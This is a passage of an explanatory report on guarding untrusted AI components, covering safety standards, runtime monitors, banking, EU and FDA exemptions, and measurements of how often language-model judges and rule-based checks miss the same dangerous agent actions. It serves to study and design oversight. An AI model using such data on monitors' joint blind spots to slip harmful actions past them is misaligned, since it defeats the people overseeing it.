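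### Aircraft: lower rigour for independent members, with a higher floor

Aircraft developers follow the ARP4754 guidelines, which the engineering society SAE International last revised in 2023 (as ARP4754B). Developers assign each function a development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. The level determines how much work they must do. Under DO-178C, the companion standard for software, they must meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D.

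To see whether they can lower a level, engineers list every combination of failures that could lead to the accident. If one member of the design can cause a catastrophe alone, they must build it to level A. If the accident requires at least two independent members to go wrong, they can build either one member to level A or two to level B. In both cases, the remaining members can drop to the level that their individual effects would justify, but not below C.

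Independence has two parts in this scheme. Two members have *functional independence* if they are built from different requirements, so that a mistaken requirement cannot affect both. They have *item development independence* if different people build them by different means, so that they are unlikely to share a coding error. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately from a single set of requirements, so their programs had some item development independence but no functional independence.

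The aviation rule is stricter than the automotive one because it sets a floor. A car maker can leave the guarded component at QM, but an aircraft maker must bring any component that could contribute to a catastrophe up to level C, however good the other members are. Level C requires developers to trace their code back to requirements and show that tests have exercised every statement. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Good design alone is therefore not enough for a learned component to meet this rule.

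### Industrial equipment: a service record in place of development evidence

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety equipment, such as a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure rises. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 3 function that is rarely needed must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and a SIL 4 function on fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Normally a manufacturer shows that it developed a component by methods suited to its level. If it lacks that evidence, perhaps because the component is old, it can argue that the component is *proven in use*. In the 2010 edition of the standard, this route has demanding conditions:

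- the component has a clearly restricted and specified function;
- the record concerns the specific configuration that the buyer will use;
- past conditions of use were the same as, or close enough to, the new ones, and analysis or testing covers any differences;
- users detected and reported failures reliably enough for the record to be meaningful.

A language model may have answered billions of requests, but the lender could not use this record as prior evidence, however large it is. The model's function is not restricted, the vendor changes the configuration, and most of the earlier requests had nothing to do with loans. Many people harmed by a wrong answer also never find out, so they cannot report it.

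Even with an excellent record, a design must meet limits on its architecture. For complex hardware such as a microprocessor, the limits depend on what share of possible failures are either harmless or caught by the equipment's own diagnostics. If that share is between 60 and 90 per cent, a single channel can support only SIL 1. With one redundant channel the limit rises to SIL 2, and with two to SIL 3. These limits hold even if the calculated failure rate is far better. They protect against errors in that calculation, because a designer who has underestimated one part's failure rate still has another part to rely on. Designers can instead use good field data on hardware reliability in place of the share of harmless or detected failures, but they still need at least one redundant channel at SIL 3.

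For systematic failures, two sufficiently independent elements in parallel can count as one level better than either alone. Adding more elements does not raise the level further. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives one reason for this kind of caution.

### Process plants: limited credit for a human response

Chemical companies use *layer-of-protection analysis* to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. Analysts estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then divide that frequency by a factor for each protective layer. Under guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, a layer counts only if it can stop the accident, is independent of the initial fault and the other layers, and can be audited.

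Suppose a faulty level controller would overfill a tank once in 10 years, and the company wants a spill no more than once in 10,000 years. The company needs to reduce the frequency of spills by a factor of 1,000. An automatic shut-off that fails once in 100 demands provides a factor of 100. An operator who responds to an alarm can provide the remaining factor of 10.

Analysts usually credit a human response with a tenfold reduction in risk, but only under good conditions. The alarm must be clear, the action simple and documented, the operator trained, and the time available longer than the time needed. If the alarm depends on the level sensor that caused the overfilling, the operator earns no credit, and the expected frequency rises to one spill in 1,000 years. A second operator watching the same screen normally adds no credit, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other.

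The lender's ordinary review would not earn credit under this rule. The officer reads the file behind every recommended refusal but has no independent indication of which refusals are wrong, and might also rely on figures the model extracted. To come closer to earning credit, the lender could flag cases where the model's income figure differs from payroll data, tell the officer exactly what to do about a flag, and allow enough time to do it. The lender can use the rule's list of conditions but has no grounds for using the factor of 10, which comes from plant operators and simple alarms.

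### Nuclear software: good production and independent checks

When the reliability of a safety system depends significantly on software, the *Safety Assessment Principles* of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation call for evidence about both the software's development and the finished product, so a station operator cannot choose between them.

To demonstrate *production excellence*, the operator must show that the developers followed suitable technical standards, worked under a sound quality system and tested every function of the system. For *independent confidence-building measures*, people independent of the supplier examine the final software as completely as they can, preferably by methods different from the supplier's, and separately assess the test programme.

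Independent work on the primary shutdown system at Sizewell B included analysing the source code mathematically with a tool called MALPAS. Analysts also compared the source code with the program stored in the system's memory chips, because examining the source alone would not have revealed errors made in translating it. The plant had a separate hard-wired shutdown system in addition to these checks.

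The regulator wants evidence about both the developers' methods and the product itself. Careful developers can still make mistakes, so evidence about their methods does not show that the product is right. But tests of the product cannot cover everything that might happen in a reactor, so the regulator also needs evidence about the methods as a reason to think that the untested parts are sound.

Where production excellence has gaps, the regulator accepts *compensating measures* only if they address the particular weakness that the assessors found. If a supplier kept no records of code reviews, for example, the operator might hire specialists to search the code for the kinds of fault that reviews usually catch. More general testing would not be enough. The independent confidence-building measures would not qualify either, because the operator must carry them out anyway and can't count them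 twice.

An operator therefore has to investigate the development work before it can compensate for weaknesses in it. The lender can't do this because its vendor does not let it see the training data, development records or weights. A second officer's signature may prevent harm, but the lender has no basis for saying that the signature makes up for whatever went wrong in training.

### How runtime assurance works

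All these rules still require some evidence about the component. *Runtime assurance* requires as little as possible, by putting a component that can't be fully verified behind one that can. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version called Simplex in 2001, and ASTM International later published F3269, a standard practice for aircraft.

One example is a drone that has a learned autopilot and must not leave a test range. Its design has four parts: the autopilot, a monitor, a switch and a simple conventional controller that can stop the drone.

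1. The autopilot proposes a movement. Nobody assumes that it is sensible.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed from sensors that the autopilot cannot alter. It checks whether the drone could still stop inside the range after making the movement.
3. If so, the switch passes the movement on.
4. If not, the switch disconnects the autopilot and gives control to the simple controller.
5. The simple controller stops the drone, which then hovers or lands. The autopilot regains control only under conditions that the designers set in advance.

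The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2×4) = 50 metres to stop. If up to a second can pass between the start of the dangerous movement and the start of braking, the drone travels up to another 20 metres. With 5 metres for error in the measured position, the monitor must intervene 75 metres from the boundary. An engineer can check this calculation without knowing anything about the autopilot.

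The monitor, switch, sensors and simple controller together form a guard, and the drone's safety depends on how often the guard fails and how often it has to act. If the autopilot heads for the boundary on 1 flight in 100 and the guard fails on 1 demand in 10,000, the drone leaves the range once in a million flights. If nobody has assessed the autopilot, the designers should assume that it heads for the boundary on every flight. The same guard then limits escapes to 1 in 10,000 flights. (Both figures assume one demand per flight, and a guard that works as well in the situations the autopilot creates as in its own tests.)

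The designers need a guard 100 times better to get back to one in a million without assessing the autopilot. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million failure-free tests instead of 30,000. Because the guard is simple, they may be able to prove much of its behaviour instead. Runtime assurance thus lets design replace prior evidence about the AI, but only as far as the evidence about the guard supports it.

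### The case for guarding AI

Bloomfield and Rushby want designers of AI systems to adopt this approach generally. They contrast "safe AI", which means trying to make the model trustworthy through training and tuning, with "safe use of AI", which means treating the model as an untrusted black box and building checks around it.

In a short position paper for a 2025 workshop, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that tuning a language model can't provide the assurance that critical uses need. The model has huge numbers of defects, each of which is rare. Developers can train away the ones they find, but many more remain, and testers are unlikely to encounter any particular one. An external check can work even if nobody anticipated the defect. The lender's cap on repayments blocks an unaffordable loan whether the model misread a payslip, followed an instruction hidden in a document or made a number up.

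They also argue that designers who know what a system is for can list the harms it might cause, decide how rare each must be, and work out how good the checks need to be. A general score for the model provides none of this. They therefore ask regulators to focus on the deployed system and its setting, and to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in risky applications. They also want vendors to provide interfaces that let customers attach checks and see the evidence behind a model.

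How well the approach works depends on how much of the system is AI. In a self-driving car, the learned parts sit among conventional components that engineers know how to assure. Even there, a guard that keeps the car away from other vehicles has to detect them, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a guard may contain AI and propose reducing the trust placed in it, for instance by giving it a different design from the main system or by dividing the operating conditions into small, well-understood sets. When a general language model operates a computer on a person's behalf, almost the only conventional part of the system is a thin wrapper around the model.

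The position paper bases its argument on long experience with conventional critical systems and reports no experiment comparing a guarded language model with a well-tuned one. It acknowledges that tuning is welcome and necessary. Tuning helps because a model that rarely misbehaves places fewer demands on its guard, as the drone arithmetic shows.

### Europe's aviation regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) specifies more precisely what a guard may replace. Its concept paper for AI that assists people or works alongside them has a separate chapter on "AI safety risk mitigation", which addresses the problem that engineers may be unable to understand the AI's inner workings well enough. EASA asks developers for *learning assurance*, which is evidence that the data, the training process and the resulting model are sound, and for explanations of the system's behaviour suited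 to the people who need them. Once developers have done what they can, they must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they add another layer of protection, such as a monitor that can disconnect the AI and hand over to a conventional backup.

EASA limits this exchange. Mitigation can cover gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not in the safety, security or ethics-based assessments. The safety assessment is excluded because, without it, the developer does not know which harms the monitor has to prevent. An aircraft maker that skipped the assessment and installed a backup would have to guess when the backup should take over.

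The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published a new version of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and the more autonomous systems that the agency calls advanced automation.

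The amount of evidence required will depend on the system's role. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as proposing to classify systems by their level of authority and to adjust assurance requirements to their effect on safety as well. A designer could therefore reduce the evidence needed by giving the AI less authority, much as the lender did when it withheld the credentials for the payment system.

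### Which uses of language models a guard can protect

Runtime assurance is unusually well suited to keeping a drone inside a test range, because the boundary is exact, the guard can measure whether the drone has crossed it, and a drone that hovers or lands away from people does little harm. Language models are often used for tasks that lack one or more of these features.

| Use | What a simple guard can check | What it would miss | Fallback |
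|---|---|---|---|
| Placing purchase orders | Approved supplier, price limit, remaining budget | Goods that nobody needs | Hold the order |
| Reading income from payslips | Agreement with a payroll record | Errors in income that no record covers | An officer reads the payslip |
| Writing software | Test results, access to permitted files only | Faults outside the tests | Keep the old version |
| Recommending loans | Repayment cap, same result when only the name changes | Many unjustified refusals | An officer decides |
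| Summarising a case file | Whether quotations and figures appear in the file | Important omissions | Read the file |
| Giving open-ended advice | Some forbidden words or topics | Advice that is wrong for this person | Decline, or refer to an expert |

The guard works best where the model acts through software with fixed rules, as in purchasing, and worst where, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, people can recognise a good answer only when they see one. A guard that looks for errors also does not help when a correct answer is dangerous. Their example is a model that accurately tells a malicious user how to make a biological weapon.

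A safe fallback can be as hard to find as a definition of harm. The lender can send doubtful applications to an officer, but an applicant may lose a house because of the delay. Officers' time is also limited. If the guard flags 3,000 of the 10,000 applications received in a month and officers can reread only 1,000, the other 2,000 need a different fallback. The lender could send them to its old scorecard, but the scorecard may discriminate too, so the lender must assess that as well. Making the guard less sensitive until the officers can handle every flag doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the guard's miss rate.

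The guard also needs assessment. A proof that the rule layer applies the cap correctly does not show that the cap is at the right level or that the payroll record is accurate. Good performance on one harm also does not count towards another, since even a perfect cap on repayments does not change the rate of wrongful refusals.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even when the correct output is unknown, a system can sometimes be probed for bias by running it several times on slightly different inputs. The lender could submit every application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and send the file to an officer if the recommendations differ. However, this would miss discrimination that works through an address or an employment history, and a model that varies its answers at random would cause false alarms.

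Where a conventional check is impossible, they would use another AI as the checker, provided it differs from the model it checks and is demonstrably more reliable. Showing that it meets this condition requires much of the evidence the checker was supposed to replace. The lender would also have to test the two models together, as with any pair of checks.

The difficulty of defining harm affects every approach. A developer who cannot say what counts as an unfair refusal can't train a model to avoid unfair refusals or test whether it makes them. A checker's task may be easier, however. The lender might use one only to check whether the model's stated reason for a refusal appears in the applicant's documents. An officer can settle that in a few minutes by reading the file, so the lender could build a test set of several hundred refusals and measure the checker's miss rate on it. The lender cannot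 build such a test set for the model's judgement of whether those applicants would have repaid.

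## What regulators allow when assessment has not been done

The engineering committees decided what a manufacturer may offer in place of missing evidence about a component. Regulators make a similar decision when they let a bank, a hospital or a public agency use a system before anybody has finished assessing it. Both sets of rules record what an authority will accept, but they are not evidence that the substitute prevents as much harm as the assessment would have.

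### Conventional models in US banks

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) lets a US bank use an unvalidated model when the need is urgent. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A bank that relies on this exception should weigh the model's limitations more carefully in deciding whether to use it, tell the relevant people about those limitations, and choose appropriate controls, such as limits on the model's use and closer monitoring.

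Law firms and consultants may call these compensating controls, but the agencies do not use the term. They don't ask the bank to show that the controls reduce risk as much as validation would have, and they set no deadline for finishing validation. The bank judges whether its need is urgent, and it could give another reason, since urgency is only an example.

The two suggested controls partly work against each other. Suppose the lender buys a new statistical scorecard and, until validation is complete, caps its use at 300 of the 10,000 applications it receives each month. If the scorecard makes a harmful recommendation in 2 per cent of cases, the cap reduces the expected number from 200 a month to 6. But the cap also reduces what the lender can learn. Under the rule for clean test runs, the lender can conclude only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent after a month without a failure,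 and would need ten such months to conclude that it is below 0.1 per cent.

Monitoring would expose a very bad scorecard sooner. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, a month with 300 applications has about a 1 in 400 chance of showing no failures. However, a borrower may take a year to default, so closer monitoring of loans is a slow replacement for testing the scorecard on old applications whose outcomes the lender already knows.

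A bank can also do much less validation even without an urgent need. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies tie the rigour of validation partly to a model's *materiality*, which depends on its purpose and on how much of the bank's business relies on its output. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only have to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. Because a bank can measure its reliance on a model by the size of the portfolio, a cap on use may count twice, both as a control while validation is incomplete and as a reason for the agencies to expect less validation. Britain's nuclear regulator forbids operators to count one measure twice in a comparable situation, but the banking agencies have no such rule.

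The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Their examples include financial loss, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions. Approving a loan the applicant can't afford fits this definition better than wrongly refusing a loan, because a wrongful refusal may prevent the applicant from buying a house but lose the bank very little money. Consumer protection law covers the applicant separately, but a bank that set its controls by model risk alone could give too little weight to wrongful refusals.

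The guidance does not bind banks as a regulation would. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models.

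### Generative AI in US banks

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is new and changing quickly, and they leave its controls to a bank's existing risk management. If the lender is a bank, the guidance therefore does not cover its language model. The repayment cap is also out of scope, because the agencies do not count fixed rules without a statistical or economic basis as models. The guidance covers only the old scorecard, which the lender keeps as a fallback.

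In April the OCC said the agencies would soon publish a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to banks' use of AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. As of 13 November, the OCC's list of 2026 bulletins (OCC, 2026) did not include it, although the agencies could have published it another way.

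In a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology, the FDIC asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of a technology from "appropriately controlled experimentation", according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The agency suggests that banks may need room to test and improve new tools before fully integrating them into critical systems. That would favour small trials in live use, but the FDIC has so far only asked about it.

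On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI. It did so under the name "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow, while technical sophistication matters less. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

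According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document before launch what the system is for, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may also assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The verb is "may" throughout, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC creates no new expectations and does not expect banks to measure themselves against the framework. Because the framework does not require a bank to assess a system first, a bank needs no exception from it to skip the assessment.

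Steptoe reports that the OCC thinks validation at a single point in time may be insufficient if a system's outputs vary from run to run, or if updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes alter its behaviour. All of these apply to the lender's rented model, so the lender would need to monitor it even after an excellent trial before launch.

Human control can lower a system's risk rating. The OCC sorts uses into four illustrative tiers based on factors such as how much harm a decision could do, whether the bank can reverse it and how independently the system acts. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting (using AI to help assess a loan's risk) as an example of the tier below. The lender's system probably belongs in the lower of these two tiers because an officer makes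 every decision. If the lender let the same model decide by itself, the system would probably move up a tier.

That lower rating makes sense only if the officer has real control. Under the framework, examiners may consider whether reviewers have the information, the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An officer with full authority but only two minutes for each file may still be unable to find the errors. The framework also distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Someone in the second role might learn of a wrongful refusal only after the bank had sent it.

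The OCC suggests that a bank whose AI system has harmed customers may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have somebody independent confirm that the bank has put things right. The lender could do this only if it had kept the right records from the first day, including which version of the model handled each application and what figures it took from the documents. If the lender launched without a trial, it could run one later, but it could not recreate records it had failed to keep.

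Supervisors seem to be asking about similar matters in private. According to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times citing unnamed sources, the three US agencies asked banks what limits apply to AI agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions and how it would shut them down. The reported questions all concern architectural and organisational safeguards rather than testing before deployment, although the sources may not have listed every question.

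### Models that a bank cannot inspect

Many banks buy their models, and a vendor may refuse to reveal the code, the data or the method. The Federal Reserve and its partners say the principles of model risk management still apply to these models. The bank, or an outside party, should validate the product, learn about its design and development data, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If examining a model's theory is impractical, validators may find it easier to compare the model with others or to use methods that help explain its outputs.

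This lets a bank replace one kind of assessment with another. The lender's trial on old applications tests how the model behaves, which doesn't require seeing inside it. But the lender cannot learn from the trial what data the vendor used in development. The agencies want the bank to understand that data, yet they accept that a vendor may withhold it. They do not explain how a bank should proceed in that case.

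A contract can provide some of what inspection cannot. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework addresses how well a bank can see what a vendor's agents are doing, whether the vendor must report incidents and changes, and who is responsible when an error harms a customer. Advance notice of a new model version would let the lender repeat its trial before the change took effect. A clause that makes the vendor pay for errors prevents harm only if it makes the vendor more careful.

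The agencies have also proposed to let banks accept more risk from their suppliers. In September 2026 they and the National Credit Union Administration published draft guidance to replace a 2023 text that they thought had implied "an impossible goal of risk elimination" (Mondaq, *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). Under the draft, a bank could accept some of the remaining risk if reducing it further is impractical or if the bank has few alternatives (The Paypers, *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, 2026).

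The lender might well meet that condition, since few companies offer the most capable language models and it can do little to make them allow testing. But accepting a risk does not replace the missing safeguard. The proposal is not final, and the OCC announced on 13 November that it was extending the comment period. Like the model guidance, the final text would not be enforceable.

### The European Union's AI Act

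The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to meet all the duties for such systems once they apply. The provider cannot make up for poor robustness with good human oversight, or the reverse. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, apart from those that detect fraud. Article 9 requires a risk management process, Article 14 a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Other articles cover data, documentation, logs and instructions for users. Before putting the system into service, the provider must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets these requirements.

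Article 9 allows some substitution between safeguards, but it sets an order of preference. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as that is technically feasible. Mitigation and control measures deal with the risks providers cannot eliminate. A provider therefore can't choose a warning or a second reviewer merely because redesigning the system would cost more. The same article requires testing before the system enters service, against metrics and thresholds the provider has defined in advance.

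An EU lender that rents a model would probably still count as the provider of its own system, because Article 25 gives that role to anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Providers of credit systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body, so the Act's broad requirement for prior assessment relies on the lender to judge its own work.

As an exception, under Article 46 a national market surveillance authority (the body that enforces product rules) may let a provider put a particular high-risk system into service before the conformity assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. An urgent business need is not enough, so the lender could not use this exception to meet a launch date.

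The authority may grant the exception only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including Article 9's requirement for testing before use. The provider may postpone only the formal procedure, for a limited period while that procedure continues.

In an emergency, police and civil protection bodies may start using a system without authorisation for exceptional reasons of public security, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. They must then request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results, though this does not undo any arrests officers have already made because of them.

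Article 60 provides a separate route that suits the lender better. As adopted in 2024, it lets a provider test certain high-risk systems on real people, in real-world conditions, before the systems reach the market. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority and may generally treat it as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

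The reversal condition is the hardest to meet for a loan. An officer can overturn a refusal the next day, but that doesn't help the applicant if the seller has already accepted another buyer's offer. To be safe, the lender could have officers decide every application in the test without seeing the model's recommendations, then compare the two. The model would not affect any applicant, and the lender would still learn how often the model and the officers disagree.

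### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025). The rules apply to *high-impact AI*, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. They would probably cover an agency that used the lender's system to decide on government loans.

The minimum practices again all apply, so the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a remedy or appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. If the agency cannot see the source code, model or data, it must test in another way. It can send queries to the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Sending the queries itself gives the agency stronger evidence,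 because a vendor that receives the test data could tune its model to them.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a particular system after a written assessment of the system's risks in context. The officer must find that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum sets no expiry date for waivers, but the officer can revoke one at any time and must keep track of those in force. Agencies must also publish a summary of their waivers so that outsiders can see how often waivers are used.

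The first ground requires comparing the risk of using an incompletely assessed system with the risk of going without it. The second concerns the agency's work and requires no such comparison. The memorandum does not prescribe a particular safeguard to replace the one waived on either ground, although the other minimum practices still apply.

Pilots have their own exemption, provided they are limited in size and length and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Where possible, the agency must tell people about the pilot and let them choose whether to take part. The agency must also follow the minimum practices wherever practicable.

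### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise an unapproved product in an emergency, once the health secretary has declared that circumstances justify it. The FDA must find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA used this power to authorise CLEWICU, software that predicts which intensive-care patients are likely to deteriorate.

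*Emergency use authorisation* lowers the standard of evidence to "may be effective", which is less than the FDA normally requires, but the agency's staff still examine the existing data. The agency can make authorisation conditional on the manufacturer informing doctors and patients, keeping records and reporting harm. The authorisation ends when the declaration does, or earlier if the FDA revokes it.

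A *predetermined change control plan* instead covers updates a manufacturer makes to a device after its review. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA has then assessed a procedure for producing new versions rather than every version. This works only if the manufacturer can say in advance what will change. The lender has no such plan from its vendor, which may alter the model for reasons unrelated to loans.

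TEMPO, a pilot that the FDA announced in December 2025, goes further. It covers digital health devices for certain chronic conditions within a payment experiment run by Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. Selected manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, which may include authorisation before marketing, while they collect and report data on how patients fare. Evidence collected during use therefore replaces some of what would have been collected beforehand, and patients bear the risk in the meantime.

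Utah has tried a more cautious arrangement. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could act without review. This protects patients in the first phase while the company gathers evidence about the AI.

If the doctors found no errors in the first 250 renewals in a class, the rule for clean test runs would put the error rate below 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows about one wrong renewal in 83, which might be tolerable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner. The calculation assumes that the doctors notice every error and that later patients resemble the first 250.

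### The exceptions side by side

| Regime | Ground for exception | Required replacement | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, conventional models | Circumstances such as urgent business need | Attention to limitations, disclosure to those concerned, appropriate controls (all advisory) | None | The bank |
| US banks, generative AI | None needed, because the OCC's framework imposes no duty to assess | None; examiners may look at limits, oversight and monitoring | None | The bank |
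| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Public security, life and health, environment, key assets | Compliance with the substantive requirements | Limited period while the procedure continues | Market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 46, emergencies | Exceptional public security reasons or imminent threat to life or safety | Request for authorisation during or after use | Immediate stop if the authority refuses | Police or civil protection body, then the authority |
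| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Testing before the system reaches the market | Approved plan, consent, oversight, reversible outcomes | Six months, plus up to six | Market surveillance authority |
| US agencies, waiver | Greater overall risk, or unacceptable obstacle to critical operations | Written risk assessment; practices not waived still apply | None fixed; revocable | Agency's chief AI officer |
| US agencies, pilot | Limited trial | Tracking, notice and choice where possible, other practices where practicable | Limited duration | Agency's chief AI officer |
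| FDA emergency use | Declared emergency and no adequate alternative | Evidence that the product may be effective, plus conditions on use | End of declaration or revocation | FDA |
| FDA TEMPO pilot | Selection for the pilot | Collection and reporting of patient data | Set by the pilot | FDA |
| Utah prescription renewal | Agreement with the state | Doctors' review of the first 250 renewals in each class | Set by the agreement | State of Utah |

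## Experiments on combined technical checks

When regulators allow a system into use early, they often name controls to keep or add, but none of these exceptions requires an organisation to count the harmful cases that every one of its controls would miss. Researchers have begun to count such cases for AI systems, mostly for automated checks on what a model writes or does.

### How often two checks miss the same action

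An AI agent with access to software tools can delete a company's database or publish a password in a single step, so developers often put checks between the agent and its tools. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compares five checks on the same 1,119 proposed actions, each labelled allow, warn or block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns that match dangerous commands. The other four were *language-model judges*, general chat models that read an action and return a verdict: three from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). The miss rates below are shares of the 560 actions labelled "block".

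The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed about 1.1 per cent, but they both missed 29 actions, or 5.2 per cent. The rule layer was less accurate, missing 13.4 per cent, but it and the Opus judge both missed only 7 actions, or 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Pairing the Opus judge with the rule layer instead of the Haiku judge would therefore have cut joint misses by three-quarters.

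Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent checks, each with the set's typical miss rate, that would let through as many harmful actions as the real set did:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two checks, the square root of their product).

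- For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n = 2.96/2.25 = 1.32.
- For the rule layer and the Opus judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so n = 4.38/2.13 = 2.06.

Two independent checks score 2. A pair scores above 2 if its misses coincide less often than independence predicts, and here they coincide slightly less often. The score is lowest when the worse check misses everything that the better one misses, and this minimum rises as the miss rates move further apart. It is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rule layer and judge. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7 per cent of the actions, scored more than 1.9 with each judge, but its lowest possible score was above 1.8, so the high score mostly reflects the gap in miss rates.

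A check can also refer an action to a person, and the figures for the two pairs count a referral as a catch. If referrals count as misses instead, the six pairs of judges score between 1.22 and 1.44, and the four pairs of a rule layer and a judge score between 1.86 and 2.09. The median φ is 0.43 for the pairs of judges and 0.01 for the pairs with a rule layer.

How referrals are counted matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if referrals count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they do not. Yang found that the choice between these counts reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most. Which count is right remains unknown, because the study has no data on human reviewers. A referral helps the lender only if an officer has time to deal with it.

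### What a further check adds

People usually report how accurate a check is by itself. To find out whether that accuracy predicts how much the check adds to a set, Yang added one more check to each possible set of three judges and counted the harmful actions that the added check caught and all three judges had missed. Referrals count as misses in this table.

| Added check | Its own miss rate | Extra actions caught, by set of three judges |
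|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 or 3 |

Alone, the rule layer is about as accurate as the average judge, but adding it to the other judges helps far more than adding another judge does. Extra cloud rules made the rule layer a fifth less likely to miss a harmful action, but the combined checks caught no more harmful actions than before. Nearly all the actions the new rules caught came from one group of cases, where all four judges had already caught every one. The blocklist is nearly useless alone, but it stopped a few actions that three judges had missed.

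A check adds protection only by catching cases that everything else would miss, and its own miss rate does not measure how many of those it catches. If the lender chose between two products by comparing the miss rates on their data sheets, it might pay more for the one with the lower rate and prevent no additional harm. Yang therefore recommends choosing checks that work by different mechanisms and then measuring how they perform together.

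Even a test with 560 harmful actions gives an imprecise estimate of how often checks fail together. The rule layer and the Opus judge missed the same 7 actions, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 2.6 per cent. Only 2 actions got past all five checks, which is too few to say much about how often the full set fails.

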